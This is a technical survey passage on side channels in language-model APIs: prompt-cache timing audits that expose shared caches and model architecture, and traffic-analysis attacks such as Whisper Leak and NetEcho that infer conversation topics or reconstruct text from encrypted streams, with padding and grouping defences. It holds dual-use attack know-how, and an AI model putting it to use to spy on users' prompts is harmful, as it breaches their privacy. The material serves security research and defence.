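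They compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_t\left|F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right|.$$

Here $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ is the share of intended hits that the service had answered by time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ is the same share for intended misses. With $n$ requests of each kind, the probability of a gap of at least $D$ by chance is about $2e^{-nD^2}$. Gu and colleagues required this probability to be below $10^{-8}$ before concluding that a provider was caching.

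With 250 requests of each kind, $D$ must be at least about 0.28 to meet that standard. For example, the test would detect caching if 60% of the intended hits but only 30% of the intended misses came back within 400 ms. This strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, even over many tests, but the test can fail to detect a cache that saves little time compared with the network noise.

The team also checked who shared a cache by sending the first text from one account and the second from another. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their users, so one customer could find out whether another had recently sent a particular text. At least five providers made changes after the team's findings.

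### What a shared beginning shows about architecture

The audit also provided evidence that one of OpenAI's embedding models is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, for uses such as search. It returns the whole list at once, so a tester times the complete response instead of the first token.

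Embedding models come in two common designs. In a decoder-only transformer, each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens only. In an encoder, such as Google's BERT, each token can draw on the whole text. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the model's internal state for token $i$ at layer $l$, and the text has $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{decoder-only: } x_i^{(l+1)} = f\big(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad \text{encoder: } x_i^{(l+1)} = f\big(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_n^{(l)}\big).$$

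Two texts begin with "The bank of", but one continues with "the river" and the other with "England". An encoder can use "river" or "England" when it processes "bank", so from the second layer on, its keys and values for "bank" differ between the texts, and those stored from the first text would be wrong for the second. A decoder-only model processes each word using only that word and the words before it. By the first formula, its states for the first three words are the same at every layer in both texts, so the server can reuse them.

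| Second text compared with the first | Decoder-only model | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Can be faster | Can be faster, if the server stores finished results |
| Same beginning, different ending | Can be faster | No reusable work beyond the first layer |
| Different beginning, same ending | No reusable work | No reusable work beyond the first layer |

The designs differ only in the middle row. Gu and colleagues found the speed-up for texts with the same beginning but different endings, which is what a decoder-only model would produce.

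If a shared beginning doesn't make texts faster to process, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be an encoder, the provider may have switched caching off, or the saving may be too small to measure. A speed-up shows only that the model reads from left to right and doesn't revise what it has read. A recurrent network also works that way, and a server could store its state after the shared beginning, but a decoder-only transformer is much more likely for a commercial embedding model.

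This result identifies a model less precisely than knowing its tokenizer family does. It was informative because some embedding models are decoder-only and others are not. Commercial chat models are almost all decoder-only, so a client would learn little from running the same test on an anonymous chat model.

The test may also be harder to repeat now. Microsoft offers prompt caching on its Azure cloud service only for models with chat, completion, responses or real-time operations, which would leave out embedding models.

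### Caches that timing doesn't reveal

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the audit on three providers in November and December 2025. He sent 4,096-token prompts of random letters, and each prompt meant to hit the cache shared its first 3,891 tokens with an earlier prompt. He also read the cached-token counts that some services report with each answer.

| Provider and model, reached directly from one account | Mean wait, miss | Mean wait, hit | Test detects a timing difference | Service reports cached tokens |
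|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 0.825 s | 0.784 s | No | Yes |
| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | 0.460 s | 0.766 s | Yes | Yes |
| Fireworks, Qwen3-8B | 0.445 s | 0.403 s | Yes | No |

OpenAI's cache was detectable only from the reported counts. Song and colleagues had already found that the timing difference they measured for GPT-4o mini in August 2024 was no longer stable by late December, although the service still reported cache hits. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can shorten the time to first token by up to 80%, but Fahey's results suggest that the saving can be too small to detect from outside, even on a prompt of 4,096 tokens.

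Groq's cache hits were slower than its misses, for unclear reasons. This shows that the statistical test detects any difference in timing, including one in the wrong direction. A tester who looked only at the test's probability would have reached the right conclusion about Groq's cache, but on doubtful evidence.

None of the three providers shared a cache between separate accounts. This fits Fahey's observation that most providers have separated their customers' caches since the work of Gu and colleagues. But accounts did share caches when Fahey went through OpenRouter, which by default uses its own credentials with the providers, so all its customers look like one organisation. On Groq, one OpenRouter account always got hits on text that another had sent. Fireworks showed a clear timing difference, and OpenAI reported hits on 4.8% of such requests. The sharing stopped when each customer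 supplied their own provider credentials.

Prompt caching can distort reference timings recorded through a gateway. If another customer has recently sent the same standard test prompt, the first token may arrive early and make the model look faster than it is. Starting each prompt with new random text avoids the problem.

### Settings that providers publish

A client can measure several properties of a cache besides its existence. The minimum cacheable length is the shortest prompt that the server stores. The block size is the step by which the reusable beginning grows, and the expiry time is how long the server keeps it. The provider chooses all three, and the two largest vendors in these studies now describe them in some detail:

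| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic's *Prompt caching* |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later; depends on request settings for earlier models | 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, depending on the model |
| Where a stored beginning can end | At the end of a message or a point the client marks, for GPT-5.6 and later; every 2,048 tokens for GPT-5.5; other regular steps for earlier models | At a point the client marks, or at the last block that can be cached |
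| Expiry | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours on request, for GPT-5.6 and later; for earlier models, typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours | 5 minutes, or 1 hour on request |
| Sharing | Never between organisations | Never between organisations, and on Anthropic's own API never between workspaces |

When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, it announced that prompts needed at least 1,024 tokens and would be cached in steps of 128. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* already listed a minimum of 1,024 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and 2,048 for Claude 3 Haiku. The rules on sharing caches matter more after the audits. Microsoft states that Azure subscriptions don't share caches, and OpenAI now warns developers that one user could probe for another's prompts and recommends a separate cache key for each customer.

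The minimum prompt length for caching is the most useful of these settings for identifying a model. Anthropic lists a minimum of 4,096 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, 2,048 for Opus 4.7, 1,024 for Opus 4.8 and 512 for Opus 5. A client who suspects one of these four can tell them apart with two pairs of requests. The client first sends a random 1,500-token prompt twice, marked for caching. If the service reports a cache hit, the model is Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and sending a new 700-token prompt twice will distinguish them. If not, sending a new 3,000-token prompt twice will distinguish Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.7.

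Text that a reseller hides in the prompt can make this test misleading. If a reseller adds 1,024 tokens of its own instructions to the start of each prompt, Opus 4.7 begins caching once the client's own text reaches 1,024 tokens, as Opus 4.8 does. The client should therefore use the token count that the service reports for the whole prompt, if it trusts the reseller to report it honestly.

Several models also share the same caching minimum. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all have a minimum of 512 tokens, and OpenAI uses 1,024 tokens for every model from GPT-5.6 on. Anthropic applies its minimums on every platform where a model is available, but a vendor could change a minimum without changing the model.

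Block size reveals more about the software that runs the model than about the model itself. Song and colleagues tested SGLang, an inference program that could reuse a shared beginning one token at a time, and they describe another team's attack on vLLM that worked in blocks of 16 tokens. A client would need the reported token counts to see such small steps over the internet, because 16 cached tokens save only about 0.7 ms by the estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters.

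Cache expiry time is the weakest clue. Clients can often choose it, and OpenAI may keep entries longer than the minimum it promises. Measuring it takes many requests with different pauses between them, and the result can depend on how busy the server is.

For older OpenAI models, the reported counts also give a clue to the length of hidden text. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI counts the 2,048-token steps from the start of its hidden instructions, subtracts the length of those instructions and rounds down to a multiple of 128. If a client sees 3,840 cached tokens on a prompt that matched up to the second step, at 4,096 tokens, the hidden instructions must be between 129 and 256 tokens long, because 4,096 minus their length has to round down to 3,840. That length describes the service's prompt, which could change while the model stays the same.

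### From a cache to a model

None of these studies identifies a model from its cache behaviour. Gu and colleagues came closest by inferring the architecture of the embedding model, whose vendor they already knew.

The time a model takes to process a prompt might hint at its size. Song and colleagues estimate that each new token takes ten times as long with 70 billion parameters as with 7 billion, so the wait should grow ten times as fast with prompt length. But this growth rate, like the time between tokens, also depends on the provider's hardware. Gu and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how easily their test detected its cache.

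A cache hit on one service from text sent to another would be much stronger evidence. Stored keys and values depend on the model's weights, so a server can't reuse them for a different model. A customer who suspects that a reseller's cheap model also answers requests for its expensive one could send the same long random text to the cheap listing and then to the expensive one. If the second request hits the cache, both listings use the same model. None of these studies tried this.

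A cache miss would be inconclusive, because the server may keep separate caches for the two names or the reseller may add different hidden text at the start of each prompt. The test also works only if the reseller passes on accurate cache counts or leaves the timing unchanged.

When some providers shared one cache among all their users, the same idea could have worked against a relay that claimed to run its own model. A customer could have sent a text directly to the suspected provider, then sent it through the relay and checked for a cache hit. Providers now separate their customers' caches. This protects users' prompts, but it also prevents the test, because the relay's requests and the customer's own no longer share a cache.

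## What padding and token grouping remove

Providers have separated customers' caches to protect conversations, and many have also started adding filler to each streamed message or sending several tokens together. They made these streaming changes to stop eavesdroppers from learning what users talk about, and did not mention hiding which model is answering.

### What providers deployed

In March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues showed that packet sizes reveal token lengths, Cloudflare began adding a field called "p" to every streamed message and filling it with a random number of characters. In a sample Cloudflare published, the token " southern" came with 2 characters of filler and " a" with 29, so the message with the longer word was 20 bytes shorter. Cloudflare also pads streams from other companies' models when customers route them through its AI Gateway.

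Most of the other changes followed *Whisper Leak*. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of the attack in June 2025 and published it that November.

| Provider | Date | Change to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | March 2024 | Random filler in a field called "p" |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Random filler in a field called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | A protection that the paper doesn't describe |
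| Mistral | August or September 2025 | Random filler in a field called "p" |
| Microsoft Azure | October 2025 | The same "obfuscation" field as OpenAI |

Mistral's *Changelog* records the change on 27 August, but McDonald and Bar Or date it to September. They add that some providers declined to make changes and others never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending several tokens per message, probably to send fewer messages rather than to protect privacy.

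According to the documentation for OpenAI's Ruby library, the filler is on by default, and clients who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth. Most of these statements date from 2024 and 2025, and a provider can change its stream at any time. Paying clients can easily check whether a stream currently includes filler by looking for the extra field in the decrypted messages they receive.

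In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *NetEcho* that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare claimed to pad its API. They overlooked OpenAI's change two months earlier, so their description of OpenAI's API as unpadded was probably already out of date.

### Whisper Leak: finding one topic in encrypted traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an on-path observer could recognise users who ask about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They also added random extra spaces to make every prompt different, so that prompt caching would not affect the timing.

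For each answer, the researchers recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings and held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

The reported score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier can catch more of the target conversations by flagging more conversations overall, but it usually also flags more of the others by mistake. The score averages the classifier's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% on this data.

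| Provider | Models | Best score for each model | Estimated tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100% | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | 1 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | 1 |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | 1 |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | 17.7–55.8 |
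| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | 1–2.2 |

Seventeen models scored above 97%. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but its table doesn't support that.) For most of these models, nearly all of the score came from message sizes. On Mistral Large, for example, sizes alone reached 100% and timing alone reached at most 64.3%. Timing mattered more where tokens came in large groups, as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where timing alone reached 83.4% and sizes alone reached 78.5%.

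The same model could leak different amounts on different servers. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's service and 93.4% on Microsoft's, although both sent about one token per message. This is further evidence that traffic patterns depend on the whole serving system.

McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network where one conversation in 10,000 concerns the target topic. For 17 models, an observer who caught 5–20% of those conversations would raise no false alarms. This projection relies on a test that produced no false alarms but included at most 11,716 unrelated questions. A true rate of one false alarm per 10,000 conversations could easily produce none in a test of that size. At that rate, an observer who caught 20% of the target conversations would raise about five false alarms for every correct detection, a precision of 17%.

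### Padding, grouping and injected packets in Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested the three defences against attacks that used both sizes and timing. Their summary shows GPT-4o mini, which was unusually vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | Service | Score before | Score after | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Live traffic with and without the filler |
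| Five tokens per message | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulated on recorded traffic |
| Injected packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulated on recorded traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or call random padding a partial mitigation in their paper, but in Microsoft's announcement they write that it reduced the attack to a level they no longer consider a practical risk. Both can be true, because a small drop in the score can greatly reduce precision when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the 98.6% score on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini corresponded to a projected precision of 100% for an observer who caught half of the target conversations. The 93.4% score on Azure corresponded to a projected precision of 2.3% for an observer who caught only a tenth of them.

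The drop in score from padding is also small compared with other differences between recordings. The same classifier scored 97.5% on unpadded Azure traffic in this test and 91.3% on the same service in the main experiment. The padding test used new recordings and balanced the data differently, so its padded and unpadded scores are comparable with each other but not with the main table.

McDonald and Bar Or found that sending five tokens per message removed most of the risk for most of the services they simulated. They don't know why GPT-4o mini was an exception. They also warn that grouping doesn't always work so well in real services, because the attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which sent more than four tokens per message.

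In the third defence, the server sends fake packets of realistic sizes among the real ones, on average about two in each gap between real packets. The score of an attack using only packet sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1% on xAI's Grok 3 mini, but rose slightly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 81.0% to 81.7%. The score of an attack using only timing fell by about three to eight percentage points on six of the eight models tested and was almost unchanged on the other two.

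### NetEcho: defences that stop at the first server

Zhang and colleagues looked at seven common ways of deploying a model and attacked six. They left out the seventh, the chat websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these already grouped tokens and padded the result to packets of several thousand bytes.

Their main finding is that a provider's defence often protects only part of the route. Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's API. OpenAI sends padded messages to the company's server, which decrypts them and sends the text to the patient's browser in new messages. Popular software for building chatbots doesn't pad these messages, so somebody on the patient's Wi-Fi can see the token lengths.

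The company's server can also undo grouping, depending on how the provider groups the tokens. Zhang and colleagues found two tokens in 98% of the packets from GPT-4o's API, while McDonald and Bar Or estimated about one token per message for GPT-4o mini. Both would be right if OpenAI put two separate messages into one packet, and the company's server could then forward them one at a time. If a provider merges the text of several tokens into a single message, as Google's API seems to do, the company's server has no record of where one token ends and the next begins.

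To measure the leak, Zhang and colleagues sent thousands of medical and legal questions, each on one of ten topics, and trained a classifier to name the topic. They gave it either the token count of each group alone or the counts plus the text lengths. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Defence in place | Group sizes only (medical / legal) | Group sizes and text lengths (medical / legal) |
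|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | None | 73.3% / 54.5% | 98.2% / 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 1–3 tokens per packet | 72.6% / 53.8% | 93.7% / 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | About 2 tokens per packet | 11.0% / 10.1% | 73.0% / 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | Grouping by the provider only | 11.2% / 10.5% | 92.0% / 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on padded Qwen3-32B | Padding before the chatbot only | 77.7% / 64.9% | 91.6% / 89.6% |
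| Qwen3-32B API | Groups from speculative decoding | 76.5% / 60.9% | 87.4% / 85.6% |

The column for group sizes also shows what accuracy would remain under ideal padding, since accuracy fell to about that level when the team simulated padding. For GPT-4o this was no better than guessing, because nearly every group had two tokens. DeepSeek's speculative decoding produced groups of one to three tokens, whose pattern still revealed the medical topic more than 70% of the time. How much padding helps therefore depends on how else the server speeds up or groups its output.

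The team also simulated dummy packets by inserting copies of real packets at random places. Adding up to 20% more packets usually made little difference. Adding 50% reduced accuracy on the legal questions from 94% to 24% for DeepSeek's API, but accuracy for the chatbot built on GPT-4o was still 90%. Even with twice as many packets, accuracy for that chatbot was 39%. Accuracy varies erratically between neighbouring settings, so it is unclear exactly how many dummy packets the defence needs to start working.

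Zhang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the whole conversation. They asked the service thousands of similar questions and picked the conversations whose traffic most resembled the victim's. They then had a language model write an answer on the same subject with the observed token lengths. They refined the result over three rounds, each time asking the service their guessed question and checking whether the new traffic fitted better.

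They report success in 95% of cases, where success means at least 50% similarity to the real conversation. That threshold is easy to meet because the examples they started from already scored about 0.69 on the medical data and 0.52 on the legal data, averaged over their three similarity measures and over questions and answers.

Character similarity better shows what the token lengths contributed. It started at 0.32 for medical answers. It rose to 0.85 for the chatbot built on GPT-4o, where the observer could see each token's length, but only to 0.47 for GPT-4o's API, where tokens came in pairs. Pairing tokens therefore made reconstruction much harder, but the observer could still guess the topic.

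### Why random filler averages out

Filler can make one message useless to an observer without protecting a long stream of them. Suppose a server adds between 0 and 15 bytes to each token, with every amount equally likely. The filler has a mean of 7.5 bytes and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{16^2-1}{12}} \approx 4.6 \text{ bytes}.$$

In a Microsoft podcast (2025), McDonald says that tokens are typically one to seven characters long and average about four and a half. A message with 12 bytes of text and filler could therefore contain a token of any common length.

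Over 400 messages, however, the average amount of filler per message is uncertain by only

$$\frac{4.6}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.23 \text{ bytes}.$$

The observer can get a good estimate of the average token length by subtracting the wrapper and the average filler of 7.5 bytes. In the earlier sentence about the house, the average was 3.0 characters with GPT-4's tokenizer and 2.4 with Llama 2's. That 0.6-character difference is more than twice the uncertainty from the filler. The subject of the conversation also changes the average, with or without filler, which makes the models harder to tell apart.

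Filler does make the observer wait longer. If $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the filler and $\sigma_\ell$ that of the token lengths, the number of messages needed for a given precision grows by the factor

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_\ell^2}.$$

If all lengths from one to seven were equally common, $\sigma_\ell$ would be 2 and the factor would be about 6.3. An observer who needed 400 messages without filler would then need about 2,500 with it. Filler of 0 to 37 bytes, close to the range in Cloudflare's sample, would raise the factor to about 31. The protection grows roughly with the square of the filler's range, while the extra data grows only in proportion to the range.

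The total length of an answer is even harder to hide. A 400-token answer contains about 1,800 bytes of text, and the filler adds 3,000 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 92. The observer can therefore typically estimate the length of the text to within about 5%. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that accumulated sizes such as this total, together with timing, explain why their attack still worked on padded traffic.

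Random padding may therefore protect the content of a conversation better than the identity of the model. Reconstructing text requires individual token lengths in the right order, and a conversation usually happens only once. The model stays the same from one conversation to the next, so an observer can average measurements over many conversations. This follows from the arithmetic, but these studies did not test it.

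If the server pads every token to a fixed size of 16 bytes, all messages with shorter tokens are the same size, and averaging a million of them reveals nothing about token length. This adds about 11.5 bytes per token, compared with 7.5 for the random filler. Tokens longer than 16 bytes would still stand out, so the server has to choose a larger size or split them. Wei and colleagues also found that a fixed size worked better in their tests, although they used 1,024 bytes.

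### What grouping hides and leaves

Grouping replaces several token lengths with their sum. If a server sends the sentence about the house in groups of five tokens, the messages contain 14, 20 and 5 characters with GPT-4's tokenizer, and 10, 23, 5 and 1 with Llama 2's. An observer can no longer see that the year became two tokens in the first case and four in the second.

Grouping doesn't change the totals, so an observer who knows how many tokens are in each group can still calculate the average token length. Over a long answer in the style of that sentence, GPT-4's groups would average 15 characters and Llama 2's 12. A constant group size therefore offers almost no protection against an observer who relies only on the average. A varying group size helps more, because a large message may then contain longer tokens or just more of them.

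Grouping also leaves the model's average speed visible, though it hides the timing of individual tokens within each group. If one model takes 20 ms per token and another takes 26 ms, their groups of five arrive every 100 ms and every 130 ms.

A server can instead send whatever text is ready every 100 ms, which makes the gaps between messages equal. But a faster model's messages will then contain more text, so their sizes reveal its speed. To hide the speed, the server has to control the amount of data as well as the timing. It must also send text no faster than its slowest model can write, or it will run out of text to send when that model is answering, which reveals that the model is slow.

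In the *Whisper Leak* simulation, McDonald and Bar Or added up the sizes and the gaps within each group of tokens. This preserved the total volume and duration of every answer, which may partly explain why the attack still scored 94.8%. The attack also scored 83.5%, well above guessing, on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens per message.

### Which signs each defence affects

The table shows how each defence affects the signs described in the earlier sections. "Measured" means someone tested the defence, on live or simulated traffic, against an attack using that sign. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the defence works.

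| Sign | Random padding | Fixed padding | Token grouping | Constant-rate sending | No streaming | Hidden usage figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported token counts | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) | Removed (inferred) |
| Token lengths | Weaker (measured) | Removed (measured) | Weaker (measured) | Unchanged (inferred) | Only the total remains (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) |
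| Bursts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weaker (inferred) | Weaker (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) |
| Inter-token times | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) | Average remains (inferred) | Removed (inferred) | Only total time remains (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) |
| Speculative decoding | Weaker (measured) | Removed (measured) | Weaker (measured) | Removed (inferred) | Removed (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) |
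| Cache hits | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) | Unknown | Weaker (inferred) | Timing remains (inferred) |

Fixed padding removes the speculative decoding pattern only if the server pads each whole group to one size, not each token.

Carlini and Nasr proposed constant-rate sending, which sends one token at regular intervals without padding. This hides timing but leaves each token's length exposed, so a service would have to add fixed padding to hide both.

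The first row matters most to paying clients, who can still count tokens on a padded stream. Hiding the usage figures would prevent this, but a provider that charges by the token can hardly hide them. According to the documentation for *ChatCompletionStreamOptions* in LangChain, a toolkit that connects programs to models, OpenAI includes token usage in a stream only when the client requests it. This keeps the default stream shorter, but any client can still get the figures.

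Receiving the whole answer at once is the simplest defence for users. McDonald and Bar Or recommend it, along with a VPN, to people worried about their privacy. An observer still learns the answer's size and how long it took to arrive, which together give a rough idea of the model's speed. That time also includes queueing and processing the prompt, so the estimate would be a poor way to identify a model.

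### No test on model identity

Every "measured" entry in the table comes from an attack that tried to infer what people asked or what the model answered. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify the model, but they left padding, token grouping and dummy packets to future work.

In their earlier timing study, Alhazbi and colleagues may have tested padding and token grouping by accident. They identified models on the chat websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and according to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's sites group and pad their output. If the sites already did so when Alhazbi's team recorded them, the score of 85% on another day shows that these defences left enough information to tell models apart. However, the dates are uncertain, and the study had no undefended version for comparison.

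The strongest clue in the 2026 benchmark, the nearly constant size of each model's smallest burst, may also survive padding. That burst may have come from an end marker or other service message. According to its documentation, OpenAI adds filler to "delta" events, which carry new pieces of text. If a server doesn't pad service messages too, their sizes would stay the same.

A useful experiment would record the same models with and without each defence and retrain the classifier on the defended traffic. Without retraining, a fall in accuracy might show only that the observer's references were out of date. The benchmark's data are public, so researchers could start by simulating padding and grouping on the existing recordings, as McDonald and Bar Or did with grouping. But those recordings come from one server, so testing how providers' defences affect model identification would require traffic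 from commercial services.

### When the defence identifies the provider

A provider's padding can itself help identify the provider. The name of the padding field adds a fixed number of bytes to each message. In a compact message format, an empty field called "obfuscation" takes 17 bytes and one called "p" takes 7. An on-path observer can't read the names but could notice the difference in size. A service that adds up to 15 bytes of padding also produces a narrower spread of message sizes than one that adds up to 37. A vendor's website that sends only packets of several thousand bytes would stand out even more.

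An observer learns little from this beyond what the server's address and the rest of the wrapper already reveal, and all of these point to the provider, not the model. The filler could still help an observer rule out a wrong guess about the provider, for instance when the traffic comes from a cloud platform that hosts many services.

The field could be more useful to a reseller's customer, who can read the messages. If a relay claims to run its own model but its stream contains an "obfuscation" field of random characters, the relay may be passing on messages from OpenAI or Azure. As with the "chatcmpl-" identifiers in the Quasar Alpha case, a careful relay would remove the field and anyone could imitate it. The field's absence proves nothing, because clients can switch the filler off.

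These differences exist because each company designed its own filler. If all providers padded messages to the same few sizes, the padding would not distinguish them, but this would require changing software that already works. Mistral warned that its new field might break applications that check the format strictly, although those using its official software would be unaffected. Zhang and colleagues think such compatibility problems are often harder to overcome than the cost of the change.

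### What request batching adds

Request batching disturbs timing even without a deliberate defence. Each message gets its own amount of random filler, so the errors tend to cancel out over many messages, but a busy server may slow down every token for several minutes. If a model normally takes 20 ms per token and the load makes it 30% slower, it will average 26 ms however many tokens the observer collects during that time, and it would look like a slower model.

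Recordings from different times of day would give an observer a better estimate of the model's usual speed. The observer could also train a classifier on both busy and quiet periods, although the models' timing patterns would then overlap more. Providers batch requests to use their hardware efficiently, so the protection from batching varies with demand and may be lowest at night, when the servers are quiet.

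### Costs in data and delay

The overhead of each defence depends heavily on the size of the wrapper. The table uses a hypothetical service with a 264-byte wrapper, like the one on DeepSeek's API, an average of 4.5 bytes of text per token and 20 ms between tokens. Its 400-token answer takes up about 107,000 bytes without any defence. Both kinds of padding include 17 bytes for the name and punctuation of the extra field.

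| Defence | Change in data sent | Extra wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Random filler, 0–15 bytes | +9% | None |
| Every token padded to 16 bytes | +11% | None |
| Five tokens per message, one wrapper | −79% | 80 ms |
| Two fake messages for each real one | +200% | None |
| Whole answer in one message | −98% | 8 seconds |

McDonald and Bar Or estimate the bandwidth overhead of injected packets at two to three times the normal traffic, about the same as in this example. They argue that providers usually care less about bandwidth than about delay or computing power. Grouping tokens saves data because the server sends fewer wrappers, unless it repeats the wrapper for every token inside the packet, as DeepSeek's API did. At this speed, grouping 55 tokens per message would delay the first text by about 1.1 seconds.

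Constant-rate sending falls between these extremes, but Carlini and Nasr's estimates of its overhead don't include padding. Padding every token to 16 bytes as well would add roughly another tenth in the example above, and the observer would then see equal-sized messages at equal intervals. The number of messages would still reveal the answer's length, unless the server kept sending filler after the answer ended.
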